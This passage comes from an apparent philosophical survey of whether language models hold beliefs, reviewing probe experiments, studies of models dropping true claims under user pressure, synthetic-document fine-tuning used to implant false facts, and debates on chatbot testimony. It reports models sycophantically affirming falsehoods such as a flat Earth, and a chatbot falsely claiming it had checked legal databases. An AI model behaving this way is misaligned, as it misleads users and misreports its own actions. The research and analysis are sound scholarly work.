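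The prompts also told the models to write out their reasoning before they answered. A strong model might write that a patient's risk is about 15%, note that the threshold is 20%, and decline to screen her. The model would be using an estimate, but it may have formed that estimate only when the question called for one. By contrast, someone who believes that N'Djamena is the capital of Chad believes it before anyone asks.

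In a separate experiment, Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about the same case several times, and asked for several probabilities after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in the probabilities for a case depended on which piece of reasoning the model had written. So a model can form different beliefs about the same patient in different conversations. Yamin and colleagues asked for the probability and the decision in separate conversations, so some of the mismatch they found may have arisen because the model reasoned differently in each.

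### Reasons for a choice

People who act on their beliefs can usually say which belief mattered, though they sometimes get it wrong. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (Freedman and Toni, 2026) tested whether models can do this. The models chose between two imaginary drugs, policies or pieces of software, each with four features rated low, medium or high. For drugs, the features were efficacy, safety, adherence and durability. Each model also had to name the feature that mattered most to its choice.

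The researchers used each model's earlier choices to estimate how much weight it gave each feature. Suppose a model's weights are 1.0 for efficacy and 0.6 for safety, and it must choose between drug A, with high efficacy and low safety, and drug B, with medium efficacy and high safety. A is one level better on efficacy, which counts 1.0 in its favour, and two levels worse on safety, which counts 1.2 against it. The total is −0.2, so if nothing else differs, the model should slightly prefer B, mainly because of its safety.

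These weights correctly predicted 80.4% of choices across four model families, each tested with and without extended reasoning. But models named the most important feature, as measured by these weights, only 61.0% of the time. Some of the mismatches occurred when the top two features were nearly equal in importance. Models named a different feature in 42% of those cases, compared with 11% when one feature clearly dominated.

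Close calls do not easily explain the 11%, and a further test suggests that the models' explanations were often wrong. Freedman and Toni took 314 cases of disagreement and removed one feature from the description of both options. Removing the feature the weights identified changed the model's choice in 59.2% of these cases, while removing the feature the model had named changed it in 36.0%.

But when the researchers replaced durability with an irrelevant feature, such as the symmetry of the packaging, models named it as their main reason in fewer than 1% of cases, so they weren't just picking words at random. Freedman and Toni describe the result as a weak kind of "superficial belief", a stable pattern in a model's choices that the model can only partly report. A dispositionalist could accept that description, but it concerns what a model treats as important, which is at least as much a matter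 of preference as of belief.

### Walking into walls

The studies so far tested separate decisions. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined series of moves by the model gpt-oss-20b, with 3,194 moves across 200 runs. In each run, the model had to navigate a nine-by-nine grid, collect a key, go through a locked door and reach a goal. At every step it received a complete map in text and moved left, right, up or down.

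Whether a move makes sense depends on what the model wants as well as what it believes, so the researchers estimated both. They used probes to estimate where the model took itself to be, whether it believed it had the key and whether it believed the door was open. They then used inverse reinforcement learning to estimate from its moves how much it valued each position. These values predicted 29.2% of its moves when it had to choose without reasoning, and 45.2% when it reasoned first. Guessing among four directions would give 25%. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because without reasoning the model strongly favoured some directions.

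The belief-action gap is the expected value that a model gives up by its choice of move, according to these estimates:

Gap = (expected value of the best available move) − (expected value of the chosen move)

If the best move was up, worth 3, and the model moved left, worth 2, the gap is 1. The average gap fell from 0.467 before reasoning to 0.268 afterwards, so reasoning seems to have brought the model's moves more in line with its apparent beliefs and goals. Part of the fall may instead come from the method, because the researchers inferred the values from the model's moves, and those values fitted the moves made after reasoning better.

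The probes placed the model within one square of its true position 95.5% of the time before it reasoned, but only 60.8% of the time afterwards, so its improvement did not seem to come from a more accurate representation of the grid. By the end of its reasoning, the probed activations may have carried more information about the next move and less about the position.

In three cases the model tried to walk into a wall, but when the researchers asked it separately about the same map, it correctly reported that the way was blocked. These cases come from a group of 13 decisions that the researchers chose mainly because something had gone wrong, so they don't show how often this happens. The separate question may also have prompted the model to work out something it had ignored when it moved. People make similar mistakes. Someone who knows the power is off may still press the light switch when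 she enters a room, and we don't infer that she thinks the light will come on.

It would be more serious if the model's reports generally had little to do with its moves. Okcu and colleagues interrupted the reasoning at many points to ask which move the model favoured and what it took the map to show. The favoured move changed 682 times, but at least one of the model's six reports about the map changed from correct to incorrect, or the reverse, in only 14 of those cases. In 66 of the 161 changes from a good move to a bad one, all six reports stayed correct. A person can also change her mind about a route without learning anything new about the roads, but if she kept abandoning good routes for bad ones, we would wonder how she was using her map.

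The written reasoning had a much clearer influence. When the researchers inserted a sentence claiming that the model's second choice was correct, the model always switched to that move if it had been less than 70% confident in the move it would otherwise have made. Even when it had been at least 95% confident, it switched in 62.5% of cases. In this model, at least, one unsupported sentence could often change the move even when the model had read the map correctly. By contrast, steering the activations in a direction associated with a particular move produced that move only 3.6% of the time, no more often than steering in a random direction, though other ways of changing the activations might work better.

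### Holding a belief under pressure

The inserted sentence was part of the model's own reasoning, but a user can also try to talk a model out of something it has said. Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, tried this with claims that the Earth is round, that the Moon landings happened, that evolution is true, that Madrid is the capital of Spain and that 2 + 2 = 4. They call a belief "core" if giving it up would require changing the many other beliefs that depend on it. People tend to hold on to such beliefs even when they can't answer an argument against them.

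The researchers put pressure on the models without giving them evidence about the claims themselves. They used several tactics:

- They argued that a model only repeats its training data, so it can't know that the claim is true.
- They appealed to friendship or trust, and asked the model to take a risk with them.
- They turned its earlier concessions against it.
- They criticised how it was arguing, for instance by accusing it of avoiding any costly commitment.

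A model gave in if it accepted the false claim or openly suspended judgment. Expressing less confidence while still affirming the truth didn't count.

All eight models in the first group, available in October 2025, gave in on every claim, usually after three to eight turns. Appeals to friendship alone often worked. One DeepSeek model wrote that it was setting aside its training data, and then that the Earth was flat.

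The second group, from February 2026, included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. Some of these models resisted appeals to friendship and explained what was wrong with the appeals. But the researchers eventually got every model in this group to give in too, mostly through arguments about whether a model can know anything. A model would concede that its confidence only reflected its training, apply this to the claim under discussion, and then withdraw the claim.

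These results show that the models could fail, but they don't show how often the models did. The researchers held five conversations with each model about each claim and counted it as a failure if the model gave in even once. If a model had a 10% chance of giving in during each conversation, and the conversations were independent, it would have a 41% chance of failing over all five. The researchers also didn't try the same tactics on people, some of whom might also say in the middle of a philosophical argument that they don't really know the Earth is round.

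Sokol and colleagues conclude only that the models did not treat these particular claims as core beliefs, which doesn't imply that the models had no beliefs about them. The researchers acknowledge that the claim about Madrid would be a rather peripheral belief for most people. A government can also move its capital after a model's training ends. A model that gave up this claim on hearing credible news would be behaving well, unlike one that gave it up because the user was a friend.

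### Facts that researchers implant

Researchers can also study persistence by giving a model a false belief and testing how well it lasts. In *synthetic document fine-tuning*, they train a model on invented articles, textbook passages and other texts that treat a false claim as true. *Believe It or Not* (2025) examined which features of these texts matter. The researchers started with poor documents, which contradicted the invented background story, referred to the false claim only vaguely, and contained unfilled placeholders for names. They then had Claude improve one feature at a time.

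Making the documents consistent and having them state the false claim directly did much more to implant it than making them realistic. The apparent credibility of their sources also had little effect, though replacing technical language with everyday language weakened the belief somewhat. This is a reason for caution about calling the result a belief, since a person would normally give a story more weight in a medical journal than on an anonymous website. The implanted state can last a long time, but it doesn't respond to evidence very well, because it responds to repetition and consistency but hardly at all to the credibility of the source.

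*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) compared this method with ways of supplying the false claim in the model's instructions. In one, the researchers trained a model on many claims, using 200 to 500 documents for each, with the relevant claim marked as a fact in the instructions. This was meant to teach the model to treat whatever appeared there as true. It worked better than putting the claim in an ordinary model's instructions. But when a user kept objecting over several turns, the model held on to the claim less firmly than models that had each been trained on about 10,000 documents treating one false claim as true.

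So models seem less likely to abandon information in their weights than information in their instructions when someone objects. But they shouldn't always persist. If a user says a chatbot has her name wrong, it should normally take her word for it.

### Does giving in show that there was no belief?

People often agree with things they don't believe, as when a guest praises soup he dislikes. Sokol and colleagues cite earlier research which found that chatbots tend to agree with their users, probably because the people who rated answers during training preferred agreeable ones. A model may therefore agree with a user that the Earth is flat, while still taking it to be round.

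The difference between the two groups of models fits this explanation. Developers had probably made the newer models less agreeable, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both described efforts to do so. This is more likely than the models of October 2025 having no beliefs about the shape of the Earth and their successors acquiring some within months. However, Sokol and colleagues stress that their experiments can't show what caused the improvement.

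But a disposition to agree explains the second group's failures less easily. These models resisted appeals to friendship but gave in when they ran out of replies to an argument. Sokol and colleagues report that no model kept its original claim while admitting that it couldn't answer the argument. Most people respond this way to a clever proof that motion is impossible. They are surer that things move than that every step of the proof is sound, so they conclude that it contains a mistake even if they can't find it. The models seem to have treated a well-supported claim as one they could hold only as long as they could defend it in conversation.

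To tell agreement from a change of belief, we would have to look at what a model does after it gives in. Suppose it has just told a user that the Earth is flat, and she asks it to plan the shortest flight from Santiago to Sydney. If it plans a route over the far south, it is still relying on the Earth being round, and its earlier statement was probably only agreement. If it plans a route that would be shortest on a flat map, the change has spread beyond that statement. The model could still be play-acting, as when GPT-4o agreed that the Earth was flat and went on to describe ships fading into the haze.

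Researchers could then check whether the model's internal representation of the claim had changed, and whether the model returned to the truth once the user stopped insisting. The role-playing experiments by Sturgeon and colleagues make it plausible that the representation often wouldn't change much. Sokol and colleagues proposed similar tests but measured only what the models said, so their results don't show whether a model that gives in has lost a belief, hidden one or never had one.

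On a dispositional account of belief, a model's disposition to agree bears on whether it has beliefs. Believers typically stand by a claim when challenged, so a model that never did so would lack one of the dispositions associated with belief. It could still have enough of the others to qualify for a proto-belief.

### Where the evidence is strong and where it isn't

The evidence for *use* is strongest when a capable model makes a single decision, where one degree of belief predicts many choices across different wordings and subjects. For weaker models, the evidence suggests that beliefs influence decisions but that wording does too. The evidence is weakest for longer tasks. It is unclear whether gpt-oss-20b's failures came from the length of the task or from the model, because Okcu and colleagues tested only that one fairly small model and nobody in these studies gave the strongest models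 a similar task.

*Persistence* depends on what a belief has to withstand. Strong models cope well with changes of wording. Resistance to social pressure varies widely between models and was better in the newer models that Sokol and colleagues tested. None of the models in their study reliably withstood sceptical argument, but the newest date from February 2026, and it is hard to say how serious the weakness was without failure rates.

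A proto-belief also has to change when there is good evidence against it, and persistence alone can't show that it would. A model trained never to back down would resist Sokol and colleagues' tactics very well, but it would also keep naming N'Djamena as the capital of Chad long after the government had moved. The most informative experiment would present the same claim to the same model twice, once with a friend's plea and once with a credible report that the capital had moved, and check whether only the report changed where the model sent the post.

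## Whether sensitivity to truth is enough evidence of belief

A car's fuel gauge reads lower when there is less petrol in the tank. A well-edited atlas lists N'Djamena as the capital of Chad, and its editors would have printed Abéché if that were the capital. The gauge reading and the atlas entry are both truth-sensitive, meaning that they vary systematically with the facts, but nobody thinks the gauge or the atlas believes anything. So it is unclear why a truth-sensitive state inside a language model should count as a belief, or even a proto-belief.

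This is the overreach objection. It has three steps:

1. Many things vary with the truth without believing anything.
2. Truth-sensitivity therefore doesn't distinguish something that believes from something that only carries information.
3. So truth-sensitivity alone can't support the claim that a model has beliefs, or even proto-beliefs.

Philosophers' usual conditions for representation don't exclude the gauge, so we can't use them to argue that it merely correlates with the fuel level whereas a model represents the facts. A representation must carry information that the system uses, and it must be capable of being wrong. Millière and Buckner give the example of a neural state in a frog that is caused by flies but sometimes also by bees. If the state stood for whatever causes it, it would stand for "fly or bee" and could never be mistaken. Many theories avoid this result by appealing to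 the state's function, which may come from evolution, learning or a designer.

A fuel gauge meets these conditions fairly easily. Its signal carries information and may turn on a warning light. If the float in the tank sticks, the reading is wrong, because the designers meant the gauge to show how much petrol there is. But the gauge fails most of the conditions for a proto-belief. For example, it can't infer anything from the fuel level or distinguish an empty tank from one that someone only imagines is empty. So a state that represents something and that the system uses may still fall far short of belief.

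The first two steps of the objection seem right, but the third is slightly too strong, because evidence we would expect on either of two hypotheses can still favour one of them a little.

### How much a successful probe should change our minds

An example with invented numbers shows how little. Suppose a model either has a proto-belief about Chad's capital or merely carries information about it, and that before any tests we think there is a 20% chance that it has the proto-belief. A truth probe then succeeds. Say this had a probability of 0.95 if the model has the proto-belief and 0.90 if it merely carries information. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it has the proto-belief is now

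(0.2 × 0.95) / (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.90) = 0.19 / 0.91 ≈ 21%

The probe's success raises the probability that the model has beliefs by only about one percentage point, because the probe was almost as likely to succeed if the model had none. Someone who started at 50% would also move by only about one point.

If the probe had failed, the 20% would have fallen to about 11%, because failure had a probability of 0.05 on the first hypothesis and 0.10 on the second. On these numbers, a truth probe's failure is stronger evidence against a proto-belief than its success is for one, though a failure may also mean that the probe was bad.

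Now suppose that researchers run a further test. They check whether the model relies on the claim when it books a flight, sets the claim aside when it writes a story in which Abéché is the capital, and gives the claim up after reading a credible report that the government has moved. Say a model with the proto-belief has a 0.8 chance of passing, and one that merely carries information has a 0.2 chance. If the model passes, the probability of a proto-belief rises from 21% to

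(0.209 × 0.8) / (0.209 × 0.8 + 0.791 × 0.2) ≈ 51%

Nearly all of this increase comes from the second test, which would have raised the original 20% to 50% without the probe.

The calculation assumes that if we already knew which hypothesis was true, learning the result of the first test wouldn't change how likely the model was to pass the second. This could easily be false, because among models that merely carry information, those that carry it most clearly may also be the best at booking flights. If succeeding on the probe raised such a model's chance of passing the second test from 0.2 to 0.5, the final probability would be only about 30%.

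For the same reason, researchers can't make a strong case by adding more probes. Ten independent successes like the first would raise a probability of 20% to only about 30%. And ten probes of the same model wouldn't be independent, because they would mostly detect the same information.

We need tests that something without beliefs would probably fail. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, recommend "severe" tests, an idea they take from the philosopher Deborah Mayo. A test is severe if a false hypothesis would almost certainly fail it. If a model that merely carried information had only a 1% chance of passing the second test, instead of 20%, a pass would have raised the probability of a proto-belief to about 95%.

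### Why internal findings need behaviour

Friedman and Duede argue that looking inside a model is not enough to discover what it believes. They describe a common method in which researchers list the features of belief, look for an internal state that has those features, and conclude that the state is a belief. Their main objection is that a state could have all the listed features and still be something else, such as an acceptance.

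Michael Bratman uses "accepting" a claim to mean treating it as settled when deciding what to do, whether or not one believes it. For example, a traveller may think her flight probably leaves at eight but accept that it leaves at seven, and plan her morning accordingly. Acceptances guide behaviour, can concern any subject and have to fit together to some extent, so they could do well on Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria for belief.

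Beliefs respond to evidence and stay much the same from one situation to another, whereas acceptances depend on what is at stake. If a friend offers the traveller a small bet on the departure time, she will bet on eight, because she no longer has to worry about missing the flight. To tell beliefs from acceptances, we have to vary the evidence and the stakes separately. Friedman and Duede think a probe that sorts statements into true and false is much too crude for this.

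But researchers could use a probe while varying the stakes. They could give a chatbot the same uncertain claim about a road in Chad in two conversations, one where a mistake would lose a point in a quiz and one where it would delay an ambulance. If the internal state changed with the stakes alone, it would look more like an acceptance than a belief. The argument therefore supports testing models in varied situations more than it supports observing only their behavior.

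Even a detailed finding about a model's internals can, on its own, support opposite conclusions. Iwan Williams examined research on how Claude writes rhyming couplets. The model can settle on "hat" as the last word while an alternative, "cat", still influences the line. Williams took this to suggest that the model's state lacks the commitment of a human intention. Friedman and Duede reply that people also keep a second plan in mind and may carry out the first in a way that leaves the second open. To know which reading is better, we would have to see how the model behaves when its first plan fails.

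They borrow the title of their paper and much of their reasoning from the neuroscientist John Krakauer and his colleagues, who criticised their own field for studying circuits without enough attention to behaviour. Krakauer and colleagues doubted that anyone could discover flight by examining an ostrich feather. Their more detailed example concerns weakly electric fish, which find objects in the dark by producing an electric field. When two meet, they alter their fields to avoid interfering with each other. Researchers studied this response by applying signals to the whole fish. They had to watch fish catch prey to realise that such broad signals mostly come from other fish, while prey produces narrow ones. When they applied narrow signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism that the earlier experiments would not have revealed.

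Probing experiments may have a similar weakness, because chatbots don't usually receive bare statements such as "Rome is the name of a country". Friedman and Duede say that a chatbot's natural environment is a conversation, and suggest varying the model's training or standing instructions, the kind of request it receives, the tools it can use and how much of the earlier conversation it retains.

One of their examples is a 2025 study by Jiayi Geng and colleagues. The researchers asked models for their views on questions such as whether to ban single-use plastics, and then observed whether the models chose disposable or reusable utensils. Next, the models debated the question, tried to persuade each other or read about it. The researchers then repeated both tests and found, without needing to examine the models' activations, that their stated views had often shifted and so had their choices.

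But Friedman and Duede accept that one can describe these results without saying the models believed anything. They would rather set aside the question of belief and investigate directly when a model is safe or trustworthy. That is reasonable for someone deciding whether to use a chatbot, but it doesn't show that we can tell what the chatbot believes from its behaviour alone.

A well-known thought experiment by Ned Block suggests that conversational behavior alone is not enough evidence of belief. Block imagined a machine that holds intelligent conversations by looking up each reply in a giant database of every possible exchange. It could pass any test that took place entirely in conversation, but hardly anyone would say that it had beliefs. Millière and Buckner point out that language models aren't literally like this, since they produce text that is not in their training data. A good case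 for proto-belief needs evidence about how a model produces its answers, to rule out such a machine, and evidence about what happens to the state in different situations, to rule out acceptance.

### Replies to the overreach objection

The objection expects too much if it demands proof of full belief, because a proto-belief is meant to be less than a belief. We credit a three-year-old with some belief-like state about the dog being in the garden without first checking that she believes it rather than merely accepts it. But if truth-sensitivity alone were enough for a proto-belief, the fuel gauge would have one, and "proto-belief" would just be another name for information. Even a low standard must therefore require more than truth-sensitivity. The more requirements it adds, such as inference and revision, the weaker the gauge becomes as a counterexample.

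Functionalists and interpretationists can reply more ambitiously that a model has beliefs if its states and behaviour form a rich enough pattern, and that there is no further fact about whether it "really" believes. On this view, a system that did everything a believer does could not merely be carrying information. The gauge isn't a counterexample, because its states and behaviour form too simple a pattern.

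This changes what truth-sensitivity is evidence for, but it doesn't make truth-sensitivity sufficient evidence of belief. Even on this reply, the rest of the pattern has to be present, and a probe alone doesn't show that it is. The reply also leaves open how rich the pattern must be.

Cappelen and Dever, whose argument Millière and Buckner summarise, start from everyday talk rather than probes. We constantly say that chatbots answer questions, and in their view we identify such acts reliably. Answering a question presupposes beliefs and intentions, so our reasons for saying that a chatbot answers are also reasons for saying that it has them. But people also say that a satnav thinks they are on the wrong road. If such talk about satnavs isn't literally true, we need a reason to treat talk about chatbots differently. The obvious reason is that a chatbot does much more than a satnav, so the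 richness of the pattern is again decisive.

The last reply is that people are incoherent and suggestible too. For example, they are more likely to accept an invalid argument when they find its conclusion believable. One such argument is that all capitals are cities and some cities are on rivers, so some capitals are on rivers. The conclusion is true, but it doesn't follow, because the premises could still be true if no city on a river were a capital. Millière and Buckner report that Lampinen and colleagues found the same bias in language models.

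*A decision theorist walks into a seminar*, a humorous blog post by Jessica, makes a similar point. In it, the audience objects when a speaker mentions a language model's "beliefs". She replies that what people report as their beliefs depends on how researchers ask, and doesn't necessarily explain their decisions. She then offers "belief-like representation", "risk representations" and finally just "states", and the audience objects to all of them. The overreach objection differs from rejecting every term whatever the evidence, because it leaves room for evidence that something without beliefs would be unlikely to produce.

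Models are incoherent and suggestible, but so are people, so we shouldn't require perfect coherence for belief. Having these faults in common with people still isn't evidence that models have beliefs. A stopped clock can give the wrong time, as a person can, without believing anything. We credit an incoherent person with beliefs because of other things she does, such as looking for her keys where she thinks she left them, and we would need comparable evidence to credit a model with beliefs.

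### Are language models indifferent to truth?

Other sceptics, the University of Glasgow philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater, argued in 2024 that ChatGPT is indifferent to truth. They called its output "bullshit", Harry Frankfurt's term for speech of this kind. A liar has to pay attention to the truth to hide it, whereas a student bluffing through an essay on a book she hasn't read doesn't care whether her sentences are true, as long as they sound good.

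Hicks, Humphries and Slater argue that ChatGPT is indifferent to the truth whether or not it has intentions. If it has none, it doesn't intend to say what is true, and if it has some, its design suggests that it aims to produce convincing text. They accept that it may be right more often than it would be by chance, because true sentences are often likely continuations of a text, but a good bluffer often says true things too.

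They call text "soft" bullshit if the speaker is merely indifferent to the truth, and "hard" bullshit if the speaker also tries to mislead people about what he is doing. They are confident that ChatGPT produces the soft kind. They suggest that it may also produce the hard kind, since its function is to seem like an ordinary person in conversation, but that conclusion depends on more controversial claims about its mind.

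Even if they are right, it doesn't follow that the model has no beliefs. The bluffing student has many beliefs, perhaps including some true ones about the book. Her bluffing shows only that her beliefs don't determine what she writes.

The first half of their argument is also less informative than it looks, because a rock has no intentions and so doesn't intend to say what is true either. Hicks, Humphries and Slater answer that ChatGPT, unlike a rock, produces text that looks like a series of claims. But according to one published reply, a machine with no mental states doesn't *say* anything, so it can't be indifferent to whether what it says is true. Under the definition proposed in that reply, which doesn't require mental states, a chatbot bullshits if it answers a factual question with a claim that hasn't been checked for truth.

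On that definition, a chatbot could stop bullshitting. In an example from the reply, ChatGPT was asked in October 2023 to describe the time the former British prime minister John Major fell in a pond, and it produced a detailed story. A month later, it answered the same question by saying that there was no record of such an event. It isn't clear what had changed, but a system that checks its answers against an outside source would no longer count as bullshitting, even if the source were sometimes wrong.

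Another objection is that the charge of bullshit applies to good and bad answers alike. It covers both a chatbot that invents a court case and one that finds a real mistake in a philosopher's draft, although most people would call the second answer helpful. Hicks, Humphries and Slater can reply that they are criticising how the chatbot produces its answers, and that a careless process can have a good result. But then the philosopher learns very little from the label about whether to revise her draft.

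Times Higher Education's *ChatGPT is not bullshit* argues that the charge of bullshit rests on a misunderstanding of both the philosophy and the technology, and notes that Frankfurt's project was moral. We criticise the bluffing student because she could and should have cared about the truth. It is doubtful that this criticism applies to a network.

The second half of the argument is an inference from how ChatGPT works to what it aims at. Concluding that a model aims only at plausible text because its training rewarded prediction is an instance of what Millière and Buckner call the redescription fallacy. Hofweber and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may also give some of a model's states the function of being true.

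Even so, a model may have truth-sensitive states while its outputs serve some other purpose. Someone writing the wrong answers for a multiple-choice quiz has to keep track of the right one, or she might include it twice. Similarly, a network that predicts the writing of both geographers and confused schoolchildren will do better if it can distinguish their true claims from their false ones. It will use that information to predict the children's mistakes as well as the geographers' facts.

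Fine-tuning can introduce another purpose, such as pleasing the user. A model that agrees with a user that the capital of Chad is Abéché may still represent N'Djamena as the capital. Similarly, the model in Sturgeon and colleagues' role-playing experiments stated a character's false beliefs with little change in how it represented them. So something inside models does vary with truth, but whatever determines some of their answers may still be indifferent to it.

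### Encoding, holding and saying

Azaria and Mitchell called their 2023 paper on truth probes *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*. The title goes well beyond what a probe can show, because it runs together three different claims about a model:

1. It *encodes* the truth. Something in its activations differs systematically between true and false statements about Chad.
2. It *holds things true*. It takes N'Djamena to be the capital, and uses this as a believer would.
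3. It *says what it holds true*. When someone asks for the capital, its answer expresses what it takes the capital to be.

A successful probe is evidence for the first claim. A model that knew it was lying would also have to hold one thing to be true and say another. This would require the second claim to be right and the third to be wrong, at least on that occasion.

The overreach objection applies to people who infer the second claim from the first. The opposite mistake is to infer from a chatbot's careless or flattering answers that it holds nothing to be true. A guest who praises soup he dislikes still has an opinion of the soup. The third claim can also be right when an answer is false. If Chad moved its capital after a model's training ended, the model might still hold that the capital was N'Djamena, and its answer would be honest but out of date.

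Millière and Buckner use an example from grammar to describe how to investigate the cause of a model's mistake. Suppose a model writes a plural verb after a singular subject. Researchers check whether a probe classifies the model's representation of the subject as plural. If it does, they alter the activations so that the probe classifies the subject as singular, and change nothing else. If the model then writes the correct verb, it probably made the mistake because it had misrepresented the subject.

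The same method could help explain why a chatbot wrongly names Abéché as the capital of Chad. If its internal state also represents Abéché as the capital, and correcting the state corrects the answer, then the answer depended on that state. If the state represents N'Djamena, something else produced the answer, such as a role the chatbot was playing or a wish the user had expressed. Neither result would show that the chatbot holds anything to be true, since freeing a stuck float in a petrol tank also corrects the fuel gauge's reading, and the gauge has no beliefs.

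## Whether hearers may treat a chatbot as a testifier

A driver can rely on her fuel gauge without deciding whether it has beliefs. Similarly, a user who asks a chatbot for the capital of Chad may have good reason to accept "N'Djamena", whatever is going on inside the network. But asking whether a chatbot is a legitimate testifier can mean three things.

People who call a chatbot a legitimate testifier may mean that it is reliable enough to believe. In this sense, a good thermometer is as legitimate as a truthful person, and so is a habitual liar on the one subject she never lies about.

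People who call a chatbot a testifier may mean that others can hold it to account for what it says. Accountability is separate from reliability. A court can punish a witness who lies under oath, but that doesn't make her lies worth believing. A thermometer may be very reliable, yet there is no point in blaming it when it is wrong.

The claim that hearers may treat a chatbot as a testifier can also mean that they are entitled to take it at its word, without first collecting evidence that it is reliable. Anti-reductionists think we may treat even strangers this way. Between people who know each other, taking someone at their word can also be a matter of respect, which it is not when we rely on an instrument such as a thermometer. If a friend says she has posted your letter and you ask to see the receipt, she may well be offended.

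### Testifier or instrument?

Philosophers usually explain learning from instruments differently from learning from people. Someone who reads a thermometer sees where the needle points and has some reason to think the device works, while someone who asks a friend understands a sentence and believes it. Freiman argues that a chatbot fits neither account, because theories of instruments deal with signs and readings, not sentences, and theories of testimony assume a human speaker.

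Freiman connects this assumption with Steven Shapin's history of seventeenth-century English science, in which a gentleman's word carried weight because he was free of the money worries that might tempt others to lie. An instrument had no moral character, so it could not testify. Freiman finds three related requirements in current theories: a testifier must intend to testify, be open to criticism as a rational and responsible agent, and be something people can trust rather than merely rely on. Many philosophers follow Annette Baier in holding that only trust can be betrayed. If a bridge collapses, we may feel betrayed by its engineers, but not by the bridge itself.

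A theory of testimony isn't flawed just because only humans meet its requirements. If accountability is part of testimony, a theory should include it, even if this excludes every machine. Freiman's charge has more force against the requirement of intention, because philosophers already relax that requirement for people. Sylvia Plath presumably didn't write her diaries to inform the public, but readers learn about her life from them, and Lackey discusses them as a case of testimony. Still, Plath was a person recording her own thoughts, so her diaries don't show that testimony can come from something with no intentions.

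In earlier work with Boaz Miller, Freiman introduced the term "quasi-testimony" for what machines tell us. They argued that machines could not understand puns or cynicism, cope with questions out of context, or notice small errors that people catch immediately. These are weak grounds for a permanent distinction, since later chatbots do much better at these tasks, and a person with no sense of humour can still testify. Freiman and Miller didn't develop the notion further, so it is hard to say what follows from calling an answer quasi-testimony.

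Freiman has since proposed "AI-testimony", which has three conditions:

1. The output states a proposition, or the hearer can infer one from it.
2. An AI system generates the output, and an algorithm delivers it, with no other human directly involved.
3. Receiving it feels similar to receiving testimony from a person.

A recorded station announcement fails the second condition because a person composed it beforehand. When a phone reads out a text message from someone's brother, the testimony is the brother's. Freiman treats intention, responsibility and trust as matters for the people and institutions behind the machine, and accepts that responsibility is hard to divide among so many of them.

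Suppose Leila and Karim both ask a chatbot for the capital of Chad, and both get the answer "N'Djamena". Leila believes it immediately, while Karim checks an atlas first. On Freiman's definition, both have received AI-testimony, which seems right, since what Karim does afterwards can't change what the chatbot gave him. But to define when a hearer gains *knowledge* by AI-testimony, Freiman adds only that the proposition must be true. If the chatbot had made a lucky guess, Leila would satisfy this definition without knowing the capital. The definition therefore needs to require some reliability.

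Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, gives an example that the definition of AI-testimony may wrongly exclude. A student generates several essays on the collapse of the Soviet Union, chooses one and submits it as her own. Her professor realises that a language model wrote it but still learns something from it about Soviet media. The essay might not count as AI-testimony because a human selected it, though the concept should help us understand just this kind of case.

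Iizuka (2024), in *Taking It Not at Face Value*, classifies the hearer's belief instead of the source. A hearer who takes an output at face value treats the source as a testifier. A hearer who uses the output to form a different belief treats the source as an instrument. For example, Iizuka keeps a clock ten minutes fast, so when it shows 1:55 he believes it is about 1:45. A person can also be treated as an instrument. If an alien with inverted colour vision reports that the sky is yellow, a researcher who has studied him can conclude that the sky is blue.

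Chatbots have quirks that hearers can correct for. Iizuka found that ChatGPT often translated the philosophical term "defeat" with a Japanese word for losing a contest, so a reader who knows this can substitute the right word. This kind of correction requires a source to be stable more than accurate. Someone can work out the time from a clock that is always ten minutes fast, but not from one that is sometimes five minutes slow and sometimes four hours fast.

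Leila takes the answer at face value, so on Iizuka's account she regards the chatbot as a testifier. Karim decides whether to believe the answer or ignore it, which Iizuka treats as filtering. People also filter human testimony, so this doesn't show that Karim regards the chatbot as an instrument. If he had just thought about the answer, found it plausible and accepted it, he too would have regarded the chatbot as a testifier. To regard it as an instrument, he would have to know, for example, that it always names the wrong one of two cities, and infer the capital from that. Karim actually believes the answer because of the atlas, and the chatbot only told him what to look for.

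This proposal describes what people do with chatbots better than a single label for every output could. But people can take something at face value without regarding it as a testifier, as passengers do with departure boards. Conversely, a father whose son always admits to only half the biscuits he has eaten can double the number and still regard the boy as telling him something. We can use Leila's attitude to classify her belief, but regarding a source as a testifier doesn't make it one, so we still have to ask whether the chatbot deserves that attitude.

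### How to tell whether an answer is true

A hearer who filters what she hears can end up with more accurate beliefs than her source would give her. Iizuka shows this with a simple model. Suppose a chatbot's answers are true with probability *a*, and a user correctly judges whether an answer is true or false with probability *b*. If she believes only the answers she judges true, the probability that one of them is true is

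*ab* / (*ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*))

When a chatbot is often wrong, the reliability of the answers a hearer accepts depends heavily on her ability to spot mistakes. If the chatbot is right 60% of the time and she judges both its true and false answers correctly 90% of the time, about 93% of the answers she accepts will be true (0.54 / (0.54 + 0.04)). If she judges correctly only 60% of the time, that share falls to about 69%.

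In *On trusting chatbots*, Magnus (2025) gives reasons to think that people are poorly equipped to judge whether to believe a chatbot. He considers five ways we ordinarily decide whether to believe something we read online, and argues that chatbots frustrate all of them.

One way to assess testimony is to judge its style. People who write like physicists have usually learned some physics, but a language model can learn the style without the physics. Another way is to judge whether the content is plausible, but Magnus thinks this can only help us reject answers. When he asked ChatGPT about the obscure "James–Rudner–Douglas thesis", it once said the thesis was named after William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis, which is obviously wrong because two of the names don't match. A plausible answer is harder to assess. People also often signal when they are guessing, whereas Magnus thinks a chatbot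 sounds confident regardless of what it claims.

We also test sources on things we already know. With a person this works fairly well, because it would be a coincidence if her knowledge ended exactly where ours does. But ChatGPT could explain the much-discussed argument from inductive risk well and then get a closely related thesis wrong. Comparing several sources doesn't help much if they are all chatbots. Magnus asks why a user who is going to consult traditional sources as well should consult the chatbot.

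The remaining method is to rely on a source's authority. In 2023, a judge fined two lawyers for citing court opinions that ChatGPT had invented. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it had replied that it had checked legal databases, which it could not do. Magnus argues that a chatbot can't be an authority because it models only discourse, not the world.

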